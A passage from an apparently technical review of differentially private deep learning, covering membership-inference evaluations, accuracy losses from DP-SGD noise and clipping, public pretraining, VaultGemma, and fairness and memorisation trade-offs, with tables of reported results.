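Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, had reached the opposite conclusion about DP-SGD. They fine-tuned an image network pretrained on ImageNet on 25,000 CIFAR images and measured accuracy and attack success after each of 15 passes. On CIFAR-100, the best setting of DP-SGD used no noise. For almost every noisy model, stopping the noiseless training earlier gave a model at least as accurate and as private. Even at σ = 0.05, the largest noise in this comparison, ε was about 7,000.

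Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) did better still. This optimiser looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, which usually helps a model generalise. Combined with clipping, it beat DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They measured privacy by an attack's average error over all members and non-members, and their main attack applied one loss threshold to every picture. The canary results show that such averages can be misleading, since a defence can score well on them and still expose almost three quarters of the mislabelled pictures. Among the defences that Aerni and colleagues tested, RelaxLoss is the closest match, because it also keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. It leaked 27 times as much as DP-SGD at the same accuracy.

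Liu and colleagues defined outliers as examples that the attack classified correctly in all ten runs. DP-SGD left more members in this group than SAM did, and fewer non-members. But the attack classifies any picture with a low loss as a member. If the same pictures were members in every run, as the definition implies, an easy member would count as an outlier even if training on it hardly changed its loss. The group therefore probably contains many easy pictures and may miss the atypical ones that LiRA finds.

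Aerni and colleagues did not test SAM or early stopping as a defence, so the two experiments don't show whether these methods would protect canaries as well as DP-SGD does. The two papers agree that, at high accuracy, the best DP-SGD settings use little or no noise, leaving mostly clipping and a short training run.

### Is the threat worth the accuracy?

In their 2026 review, Jebreel and colleagues go further and argue that membership inference is too weak a threat to justify differential privacy's loss of accuracy. They examined 61 combinations of attack and dataset from 13 influential papers and asked whether each attack would work in practice:

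- The target model should not overfit, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most ten points above its test accuracy. Of the 37 cases with enough information, 10 passed.
- The model should be accurate enough for someone to deploy, within 5% of the best known result. Of 50 cases, 12 passed.
- At least 95% of "member" guesses should be right when one candidate in ten is a member. Of all 61 cases, 16 passed.
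- The attack should be affordable. Eight of the 13 attacks had high computing costs, usually because they train several extra models.

No attack passed all four tests. For most datasets, the review recommends ordinary remedies for overfitting. If the data could reveal something sensitive, it suggests training on a sample of the population or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones.

The criticism of the target models is fair, since an attack's success on a badly overfitted network is weak evidence about a well-trained one. But most of these success rates are averages over a dataset, and the conclusion changes for exposed records. If the review's precision test is applied to the canary results, "member" guesses would be right 97% to 99% of the time against every heuristic defence. They would be right 75% of the time against the DP-SGD model with 88% accuracy and 91% of the time against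 the one with 91% accuracy, both below the test's 95% threshold.

The undefended network also nearly passes the review's other tests. Its test accuracy is just short of the 94.5% that the review would require on CIFAR-10, so the gap between its training and test accuracy is at most about six points. It clearly fails only the test on computation, because the attack needs 63 shadow models. Training that many is manageable for a small image network but prohibitive for a large language model.

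Much of the disagreement is about whose risk counts. A developer who asks how many people an attacker could identify may reasonably find the risk small. But a patient with a rare condition needs to know whether an attacker could identify them, and the average is a poor guide to that. Aerni and colleagues argue that evaluators should state which of these risks they measure. They also point out that a test on the most exposed natural records measures a risk between the average and the proof's worst case, in which the attacker designs the whole dataset.

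### Outputs that the guarantee does not cover

Most audits assume that the attacker sees only the model or its predictions, but some services also explain their decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the result, such as the extra income that would have secured a loan. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues tested whether such explanations help an attacker who uses shadow models in *Explanations Leak* (2026). They trained DP-SGD models to tell from brain signals whether a person's eyes were open, and to locate a device from Wi-Fi signals.

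| ε | Brain signals, attack accuracy without explanations | With explanations | Wi-Fi, attack accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 43% | 37% | 48% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% | 44% | 70% |
| 5 | 38% | 74% | 61% | 74% |
| 10 | 57% | 68% | 65% | 70% |

Explanations helped the attacker at every ε, but the individual percentages are harder to interpret because the test was probably unbalanced. If half of the test records were members, an accuracy of 26% would be worse than a coin toss, and differential privacy would limit accuracy to about 64% at ε = 3, well below the 79% in the table.

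Another reason for the high figures is that Ezzeddine and colleagues built the explainer from the training data itself, so its answers can reveal records that DP-SGD protects in the model. The DP-SGD guarantee does not cover a second program that has its own access to the private data. It would cover an explainer that used only the model and public examples, but one that searches the training set needs its own noise and its own share of ε.

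## How much accuracy is lost as epsilon shrinks, and why?

The best private classifiers for CIFAR-10 that use no real public images reach about 82% accuracy at ε = 8 and 72% at ε = 1, compared with about 94% for ordinary training. Classifiers pretrained on public photographs lose a few points on everyday pictures but more on medical scans. Accuracy falls because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's update, clipping biases the gradients, and the privacy budget limits the number of training steps.

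### Noise in every parameter

DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the summed gradient. With d parameters, the noise vector is about σC√d long, while each clipped gradient is at most C long regardless of d. If the running example has a million parameters, the noise is about 1,000C long. The sum of the 500 clipped gradients is at most 500C long, and it reaches that length only if they all point the same way. If they partly cancel and their sum is 50C long, the noise is 20 times that length.

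Papernot and colleagues used this growth with √d to help explain why larger networks did worse under DP-SGD. De, Berrada and colleagues (*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, 2022) then reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a 40-layer network, almost ten points above the previous best.

The two findings are compatible, because the length of the noise overstates its harm. A random displacement raises the loss only in directions where the loss curves upwards. For a learning rate η and a planned batch size B, the noise in one step raises the expected loss by about

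½ · (ησC/B)² · (sum of the loss's curvature over all d directions).

A parameter that hardly affects the loss makes the noise vector longer but adds almost nothing to this sum. Batch size matters more, since doubling B at the same σ and η cuts the harm from the noise to a quarter.

### What halving epsilon does to a batch

The next table shows how much noise the running example needs at smaller values of ε. The figures come from the normal approximation with δ = 10⁻⁵, and the third column assumes a million parameters and a clipped gradient sum of norm 50C.

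| ε | σ needed for 10,000 steps | Signal length / noise length in one batch | Steps allowed if σ stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.032 | 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.019 | 870 |

Halving ε from 6 to 3 raises the noise by 55%, and halving it again raises the noise by another 73%. The developer can instead keep the noise level σ at 1 and stop earlier, but then the model makes only 30 passes over the data at ε = 3 and fewer than nine at ε = 1.5, compared with 100 at ε = 6. Ordinary training has no such limit on the number of passes. De and colleagues found that each batch size has a best number of steps for a given ε. With fewer steps the model learns too little, and with more steps each one needs too much noise.

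A larger dataset reduces this loss of accuracy. With 500,000 records and batches of 5,000, the sampling rate is still 0.01, so the same σ and number of steps give the same ε. The sum of the clipped gradients is ten times as large, but the noise is unchanged. At ε = 1.5 the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0.19, nearly four times the ratio at ε = 6 with the original dataset. Training takes ten times the computation, and ε rises slightly if the developer also lowers δ to suit the larger dataset.

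### The bias from clipping

Noise averages out over many steps, but the error from clipping does not. Suppose a model predicts a number x using a single parameter θ, with a loss of ½(θ − x)². Ninety records have x = 0 and ten have x = 10. Ordinary training settles at the mean, θ = 1. With a clipping threshold of C = 0.5, each of the ten records contributes a gradient of at most 0.5 in size, and the two groups balance at θ = 0.056. A million records in the same proportions would balance at the same point. Raising C to 10 would remove the bias but make the noise 20 times as large.

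According to De and colleagues, the clipped update is not in general the gradient of any function, so DP-SGD does not exactly minimise any loss. But in many image experiments, noise lowers accuracy more than clipping does. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) reports 66.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a network trained with clipping but no noise. With noise, the same method reached 44.2% at ε = 8 and 30.7% at ε = 3.

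### Image classifiers trained from scratch

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Their CIFAR-10 model, which used layers pretrained on CIFAR-100, reached 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2, compared with about 80% without privacy. In 2020, Papernot and colleagues reached 66.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.53 without pretraining.

The table shows later results on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues first trained their network on computer-generated textures, which contain no one's data. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) tested an optimiser that needs little tuning.

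| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2023 | 72.3% | – | 81.9% | – |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues, 2025 | – | 50.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Tang and colleagues also reached about 80% at ε = 3. The 2025 results are lower because the experiment used a smaller network and nearly default settings. On the same 16-layer design at ε = 8, Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 71.0% with ordinary DP-SGD, while Tang and colleagues report 79.5% for the recipe of De and colleagues. The training recipe alone can therefore raise accuracy by more than eight points at the same ε.

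Small differences between methods are less reliable. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) retested 11 methods whose inventors had claimed record results. All 11 results were reproduced in their original settings, but only seven methods fully kept their gains on other datasets or networks. The noise in private training makes results vary more from run to run, so a method can appear better because of one lucky run.

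*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (July 2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, against 56.4% for DP-SGD. The two results are not comparable, because the newer paper's guarantee covers the images but not their labels. In a medical dataset, the label may be the diagnosis.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy training from scratch at ε = 8. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1%, just below the best result they cite, 39.2%. A network of similar design trained without differential privacy gets about 76%.

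### Starting from public data

Pretraining on public images and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning removes most of the accuracy loss on everyday photographs. De and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. For ImageNet itself, they pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of about four billion images, and reached 84.4% at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% for the same network fine-tuned without privacy. On CIFAR-100, Hudişteanu and colleagues' best model reached 83.6% at ε = 8, compared with 90.5% without privacy.

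These scores may reflect the public data more than the private training. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that one large model pretrained on web images scored 99.75% on CIFAR-10 before training on any CIFAR-10 images. On EyePACS, which contains retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, the same model had an AUC of 50.7%, about the same as random guessing.

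They then trained on EyePACS at several values of ε. The AUC here measures diagnosis, not an attack.

| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public data, best private method | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, all layers fine-tuned | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Public images helped at every ε, and most at the larger values. The best published non-private model has an AUC of 95.1%, so the small gap between the last two columns partly reflects a weak non-private baseline. Several techniques that had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not help on EyePACS.

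Chest X-rays show a similar pattern. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares models trained from random weights with models pretrained on ImageNet on five X-ray collections, using a score on which guessing gets about 50. Private models trained from random weights scored between 50 and 57 on all five, even at ε = 9. Models pretrained on ImageNet scored 9 to 15 points lower at ε = 9 than without privacy. Tightening ε from 9 to 1 lowered their scores by another 17 points on one collection and by 2 to 6 points on the other four, where the drop from no privacy to ε = 9 was larger.

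### VaultGemma, a language model with private pretraining

Google released VaultGemma 1B in September 2025. It was the largest language model with public weights whose whole pretraining had a differential privacy guarantee. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments).

Someone whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection than ε = 2. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate.

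VaultGemma's noise multiplier was only 0.61, which would give the running example an ε of about 21. VaultGemma's guarantee is much stronger because its training data had 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, and each step sampled about 518,000 of them, or about one in 25,000. The large batch also made the noise small relative to the signal. The noise in the averaged gradient had a length of about 0.04C across a billion parameters, compared with 2C across a million in the running example.

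To test memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They counted exact matches and near matches, which differed by at most 10%. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some text and VaultGemma reproduced none, though the test covers only verbatim or near-verbatim copying.

VaultGemma did much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

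| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

One team estimates that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. The accuracy gap is widest on trivia questions, where the answer may appear in only a few training documents, and narrowest on questions about social situations.

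### Private models and false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often such models make false claims. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and asked it to write the article. A second model split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The score is the average share of claims that the real article supports.

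| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics | 51.9% | 49.4% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Science topics added after 2020 | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 26.6% | 28.7% | 22.0% | 17.6% |

GPT-2 predates most of the AI topics, so it is easy to beat on them. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles and GPT-2's did not. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models. Gemma 3 used a newer training recipe, and Gemma 2 2B used the same data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters.

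A fine-tuning experiment by Ramesh and colleagues isolates the effect of privacy better. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, the model scored 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had not seen these articles, scored 32.9%, so the model seems to have learned nothing about them from fine-tuning at ε = 8. Scores on science topics fell less, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

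The automatic checker agreed only moderately with people, so five graduate students also rated claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the better half of the articles, they found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those from the model at ε = 16. On science topics, the private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private model while making more false claims, so the problem could not be seen from perplexity.

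Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens the model's predictions. The private models spread their probability over more candidate words, which makes wrong continuations more likely. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't prove that flattening causes the errors.

### Who loses the most accuracy

In the 100-record example, clipping removes almost all the influence of the ten records with x = 10. Noise also hurts small groups more. Suppose a group of k records shares a pattern, and each record's clipped gradient has a component of 0.1C in the pattern's direction. In the running example, the group's total signal over the run is 0.1k/σ times the noise in that direction. For 25,000 records, this ratio falls from 2,500 at ε = 6 to about 930 at ε = 1.5, which hardly matters. For 50 records, it falls from 5 to 1.9, so the model may miss the pattern.

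Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that DP-SGD models lost the most accuracy on classes and groups with few examples. A gender classifier was less accurate for people with darker skin even without privacy, and DP-SGD widened the gap. People in such groups may also get less privacy protection, since Yu and colleagues found weaker individual privacy guarantees for groups on which a model was less accurate.

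Later papers agree on the mechanism but disagree about how often it widens gaps in practice. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) found unequal accuracy losses even with slight imbalances and loose privacy guarantees. But in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues chose the best network design separately for private and non-private training, and the differences between groups then usually shrank or barely changed. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained networks on medical images in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* and found that gaps between demographic groups were no larger than without privacy. Much of the extra inequality therefore seems to come from private models that learn poorly overall. A well-pretrained model has less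 to learn from the private data, so its accuracy on small groups depends less on that data.

### Is some of the loss unavoidable?

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate model sometimes has to memorise. The argument runs as follows:

1. Real data contain many rare types of example, such as boats on land, and in any training set many of these types appear exactly once.
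2. A learner cannot tell whether a one-off example is a freak or the only sample of a type that makes up about 1 in n of all future examples, where n is the size of the training set.
3. If the data have a long tail of rare types, enough of the one-offs are of the second kind that ignoring them costs accuracy, on average about 1/n for each one.
4. Fitting a one-off means getting its label right only because it was in the training data, and differential privacy limits exactly that.

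Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 records in the running example are the only ones of their type, that these types supply 6% of future examples, and that a model trained without the relevant record would guess the right one of ten labels 10% of the time. By the trade-off curve, including the record can raise that chance to at most 51% at ε = 6, 29% at ε = 3 and 16% at ε = 1. If ordinary training gets all these examples right, any private model must lose at least 2.9 points of accuracy at ε = 6, 4.3 at ε = 3 and 5.1 at ε = 1. Types that appear two or three times add a little more to the loss.

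These figures depend on invented proportions, but the losses on CIFAR-10 are so much larger that rare cases probably explain only part of them. CIFAR-10 accuracy at an ε of about 8 rose from 66% to 81% between 2020 and 2022 without public data, so those 15 points of loss were avoidable. Papernot and colleagues accept that a long tail may make some loss inevitable, but point out that it cannot explain the loss on simple benchmarks such as MNIST, where their model had 98.1% accuracy at ε = 2.93, compared with 99.0% without privacy.

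The results for pretrained models are consistent with Feldman's theorem, because those models can learn rare types from public data, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. The theorem predicts a loss of accuracy when the rare cases exist only in the private data, as they may in a hospital's records. It also fits the experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which the last 0.7 points of accuracy came with a sharp rise in leakage.

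To test directly how well a model learns rare facts, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over invented statements about the capitals of fictional places, with each statement appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none.

Feldman's limit alone doesn't explain this result, because a guarantee for one record barely limits what a model can learn from 60 copies. The noise was too large for the signal. The training set had only 30 facts, in 580 sentences per pass, and a larger set with bigger batches would have given each fact a better chance of being learned at the same ε. The experiment shows that accuracy falls first on rare facts, but its thresholds won't carry over to a model like VaultGemma.

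### A lower bound on the noise

Ertan and van Dijk proved in January 2026 that DP-SGD cannot have both very little noise and strong privacy. Their theorem covers one pass of shuffled training with M batches. In terms of the attacker's advantage, at least one of these must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or best advantage ≥ ½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

For the running example's 100 batches per pass, either σ is at least 0.33 or some attacker has an advantage of at least 0.43.

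The proof uses a simple attack in which the attacker takes one reading per batch, in units of the noise's standard deviation, and flags the record as a member if the highest reading exceeds 3.03. If the record is absent, all 100 readings are pure noise, and the highest exceeds 3.03 about 11% of the time. If the record is present, one reading is centred on 1/σ, which rises as the noise shrinks. At σ = 0.33 the centre is 3.03, so that reading exceeds the threshold half the time. Counting the other 99 readings, the attacker flags about 56% of members and 11% of non-members.

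The theorem assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients in each batch. It also assumes that the target's gradient reaches the clipping norm and that the batches divide the dataset evenly. For Poisson sampling, the threshold for σ is the same and the bound on the advantage is about 37% lower. Ertan and van Dijk leave open the case of training over several passes.

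The threshold is far below the noise needed for useful privacy guarantees. For CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and σ at the threshold of 0.29, they calculate that ε is at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25. The running example, with σ = 1, has more than three times the threshold noise, so the theorem does not restrict it.

In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, even the threshold noise reduced accuracy sharply. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 image network trained for 25 passes fell from 82.2% to 43.4% with shuffled batches of 128, and from 79.5% to 61.9% with batches of 512. But they kept optimiser settings chosen for training without noise, so these figures overstate the necessary loss. The DP-SGD recipe of De and colleagues reaches 56.8% at ε = 1 with σ = 9.3, about 30 times as much noise.

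They also argue that a larger dataset cannot remove this bottleneck. This holds for σ, whose threshold falls extremely slowly as M grows, but accuracy depends on the noise relative to the batch size, and a larger dataset allows larger batches at the same ε. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is well above its threshold of about 0.22, yet the noise in its averaged gradient was only 4% of the clipping norm.

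## What keeps more accuracy at the same epsilon, and does leakage stay the same?

Larger batches, layers that suit DP-SGD, augmented copies of each example and pretraining on public data raise accuracy at a fixed ε. Leakage can differ widely between models with the same ε, and some settings that raise accuracy, such as a larger batch or more steps, also make attacks easier.

### Building up one recipe

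De and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 recipe one change at a time at ε = 8. They started with a 40-layer network without normalisation layers, trained in batches of 256. They measured accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training.

| Change, added to those above it | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 50.8% | 51.2% | 0.4 |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 67.9% | 1.6 |
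| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 73.4% | 3.4 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 74.7% | 3.5 |
| 16 augmented copies of each image | 78.4% | 79.4% | 1.0 |
| Averaged parameters | 79.7% | 81.5% | 1.8 |

Deep networks train poorly without normalisation, so group normalisation gives the largest accuracy gain. Like group normalisation, weight standardisation doesn't mix information between records, because it rescales the network's weights instead of the values passing through it.

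Augmentation means training on altered copies of an image, such as crops and mirror images. The usual method, one random alteration each time an image appears, lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, probably because it makes gradients more variable. De and colleagues reduce that variation by averaging the gradients of 16 copies. They clip the average, so each image still contributes at most C to the sum. If DP-SGD clipped each copy separately, one image could move the sum by 16C, and the noise would have to be 16 times as large for the same ε. Their method requires 16 times as many gradient calculations as using one copy.

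Parameter averaging releases a running average of recent models instead of the last one. The noise added at each step is independent, so it partly cancels in the average. Averaging doesn't increase epsilon because the privacy proof already assumes the attacker can see every intermediate model. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) still describes large batches, group normalisation, augmented copies and weight averaging as common practice.

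### How far a larger batch helps

The noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B, where B is the planned batch size. Dividing by C gives the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is 1/500 = 0.002 in the running example. At a fixed ε, a larger batch also raises the sampling rate, so σ has to rise too. When σ is large, μ is close to q√T/σ. Writing q as B/n, with n the number of records, and rearranging gives

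σ/B ≈ √T / (μ·n).

The noise-batch ratio has a floor that no batch size can go below, which is 100/(1.31 × 50,000) = 0.0015 in the running example. By the normal approximation, doubling the batch to 1,000 lowers the ratio from 0.0020 to 0.0017 at the same ε, and a batch of 5,000 reaches the floor with ten times the original computation. Only more data, fewer steps or a larger ε can lower the ratio further.

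If a developer can run only a fixed number of passes over the data, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the best batch size in this case is the one that accumulates the least noise over the run, provided that enough steps remain. In one experiment, about 20 steps were enough.

### A scaling law for private language models

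McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how loss depends on the noise-batch ratio, model size and number of steps. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise, then fitted a function to the losses. A developer can use this function to choose a training setup for a given dataset size, ε and computing budget. The developer lists the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that fit the budget, calculates the noise-batch ratio of each, and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss.

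The table gives the combinations at which extra computation stops helping much, with δ = 10⁻⁸.

| Training sequences | ε | Predicted loss | Parameters | Steps | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.73 | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 |
| **10 million** | **4** | **2.81** | **49 million** | **11,000** | **220,000** |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.15 | 70 million | 12,000 | 740,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 2.26 | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 |
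| 100 million | 4 | 1.66 | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 |

In the bold row, the sampling rate is 0.022, and the normal approximation gives σ ≈ 3.3 and a noise-batch ratio of 0.000015. This ratio is within 3% of its floor, so a larger computing budget would barely help. More data would help much more. At ε = 1, training on ten times as many sequences lowers the loss from 3.73 to 2.26, almost as much as raising ε to 16 would.

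Private training also favours much smaller models than ordinary training, where the usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, which means models 10 to 50 times smaller for the same computation. A BERT model sized by the ordinary rule did very badly at most values of ε. The best private configuration matched its loss with less than a hundredth of the computation.

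The row in bold implies about 240 passes over the data, but the experiments made less than one. The law therefore counts repeated text as new, and real training on 10 million sequences might do worse. McKenna and colleagues also found that small batches sometimes reached a lower loss than large ones at the same noise-batch ratio, and they could not explain why. Even so, a refined version of the law predicted the final loss of *VaultGemma* to within 1%.

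### Clipping without a fixed threshold

Developers usually have to find a good clipping norm by trial and error. Automatic clipping removes it by rescaling every gradient g to g/(|g| + r), where r is a small constant, so that every length stays below 1 and all but the shortest gradients end up close to it. DP-PSAC, a later version, uses g/(|g| + r/(|g| + r)), which keeps the same limit but enlarges the shortest gradients less. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, set out both formulas. With r = 0.01 they give these lengths:

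| Original length | Ordinary clipping, C = 1 | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The guarantee is the same in all three columns because no record contributes more than 1. But a record with a gradient of length 0.1 contributes nine times as much under automatic clipping as under ordinary clipping, while the noise stays the same. Records the model already fits well therefore lose some of the extra protection they got from having short gradients. Ordinary clipping with a very low C has the same effect.

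Adaptive clipping adjusts the clipping threshold during training, for instance towards the median gradient length. Measuring that median uses some of the privacy budget. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) notes that such methods often replace one setting with others, such as the target quantile.

*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate measurement. A gradient of length 0.6C leaves room for new coordinates of length 0.8C before the whole vector reaches length C, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. SlaClip uses this slack to record roughly how long the gradient was. DP-SGD then sums the extended vectors and adds noise to every coordinate as usual. SlaClip estimates the distribution of gradient lengths from the extra coordinates of the noisy sum and uses it to set the next step's threshold. The privacy guarantee is the same as ordinary DP-SGD's, and in comparisons at matched privacy budgets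 SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting.

Other methods change the shape of the noise. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes AdaClip as dividing each coordinate by an estimate of its typical variation before clipping, then multiplying it back after adding noise. A coordinate that hardly varies therefore receives very little noise. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) also rotates the coordinates, using directions estimated from noisy gradients that training has already released. It reports higher accuracy than other adaptive methods at the same privacy budget.

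Part of the benefit of these methods is that they need less tuning, and the reported ε usually leaves out the privacy loss from tuning. De and colleagues, for example, tried many settings on the private data and reported ε for the final run alone. The choice of optimiser also affects how much tuning is needed. According to the analysis in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, the best learning rate for DP-SGD is proportional to ε, while the best rate for a method that uses only the sign of each coordinate hardly changes. A developer who moves to a smaller ε would therefore have to retune the learning rate for DP-SGD but not for the sign-based method.

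### Training few parameters

After public pretraining, a developer can train only the last layer, which turns the network's features into labels. Noise then disturbs far fewer parameters, but the features cannot adapt to the private data. De and colleagues compared the two on a network pretrained on ImageNet:

| Private data | Layers trained | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last | 93.1% | 94.2% |
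| CIFAR-10 | All | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Last | 70.3% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | All | 67.4% | 81.8% |

On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, training the last layer alone gave higher accuracy than training every layer at ε = 1 and lower accuracy at ε = 8. On Places-365, a set of 1.8 million pictures of scenes, privacy at ε = 8 lowered the accuracy of last-layer training only from 54.5% to 54.4%. Training every layer gave 55.1% with privacy and 57.0% without.

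Training one layer also takes little compute, because the features of each image need calculating only once. This let De and colleagues use batches of 262,144 on ImageNet.

### Noise that cancels over time

Ordinary DP-SGD draws fresh noise at each step, and over T steps the noise adds up to a standard deviation of σC√T. Correlated-noise methods, also called matrix mechanisms, subtract part of the earlier noise in later steps, so less of it remains in the final parameters.

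Suppose each step adds a new noise draw minus half of the previous step's draw. An attacker who sees every step can partly reverse the subtraction, so the draws must be larger to give the same guarantee. If each record enters only one step, and the attacker knows which, the draws must be 1/√(1 − 0.5²) = 1.15 times as large. After many steps, the total noise is then about 0.5 × 1.15 = 0.58 times the total from independent noise.

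The gain shrinks when the same records are used in many steps, because each record's contributions then reinforce each other. Privacy accounting for secret sampling is also harder when the noise is correlated across steps. The 2026 work on matrix mechanisms under random allocation addresses this.

### Is public data really public?

Pretraining on public data raises accuracy more than any of these techniques. On ImageNet, the best accuracy without it was about 39% at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, cite these figures but question what they mean.

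Their main objection is that data anyone can download may still be personal. People post contact details for one purpose, and others upload pictures of them without asking. A model can memorise such material in pretraining, and DP-SGD in fine-tuning does not protect it. If the model later reveals someone's details and they complain, the developer can only answer that those details were not in the dataset it chose to protect. Even ImageNet contains pictures of children and of nudity. TinyImages, the web collection from which researchers drew CIFAR-10, has since been withdrawn on privacy grounds.

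They also doubt the benchmarks, because every class in CIFAR-10 has an identical class in ImageNet. A model pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes, so private fine-tuning mostly adapts it to small pictures. The later results on retina photographs support this criticism, since the public model alone did no better than guessing. Pretraining still improved accuracy there after fine-tuning.

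A third concern is that the strongest pretrained models were too large for phones, so users would have to send their private data to a company's servers. Small models have since improved a great deal, which weakens this concern.

The guarantee still holds for the fine-tuning data, but the objection is to calling the whole model private. *VaultGemma* also warns that private fine-tuning alone can create a "false sense of security". Private pretraining is one way to address this. Tramèr and colleagues suggest others, such as pretraining on carefully curated sources or on data whose owners have agreed to that use.

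### The same epsilon, different memorisation

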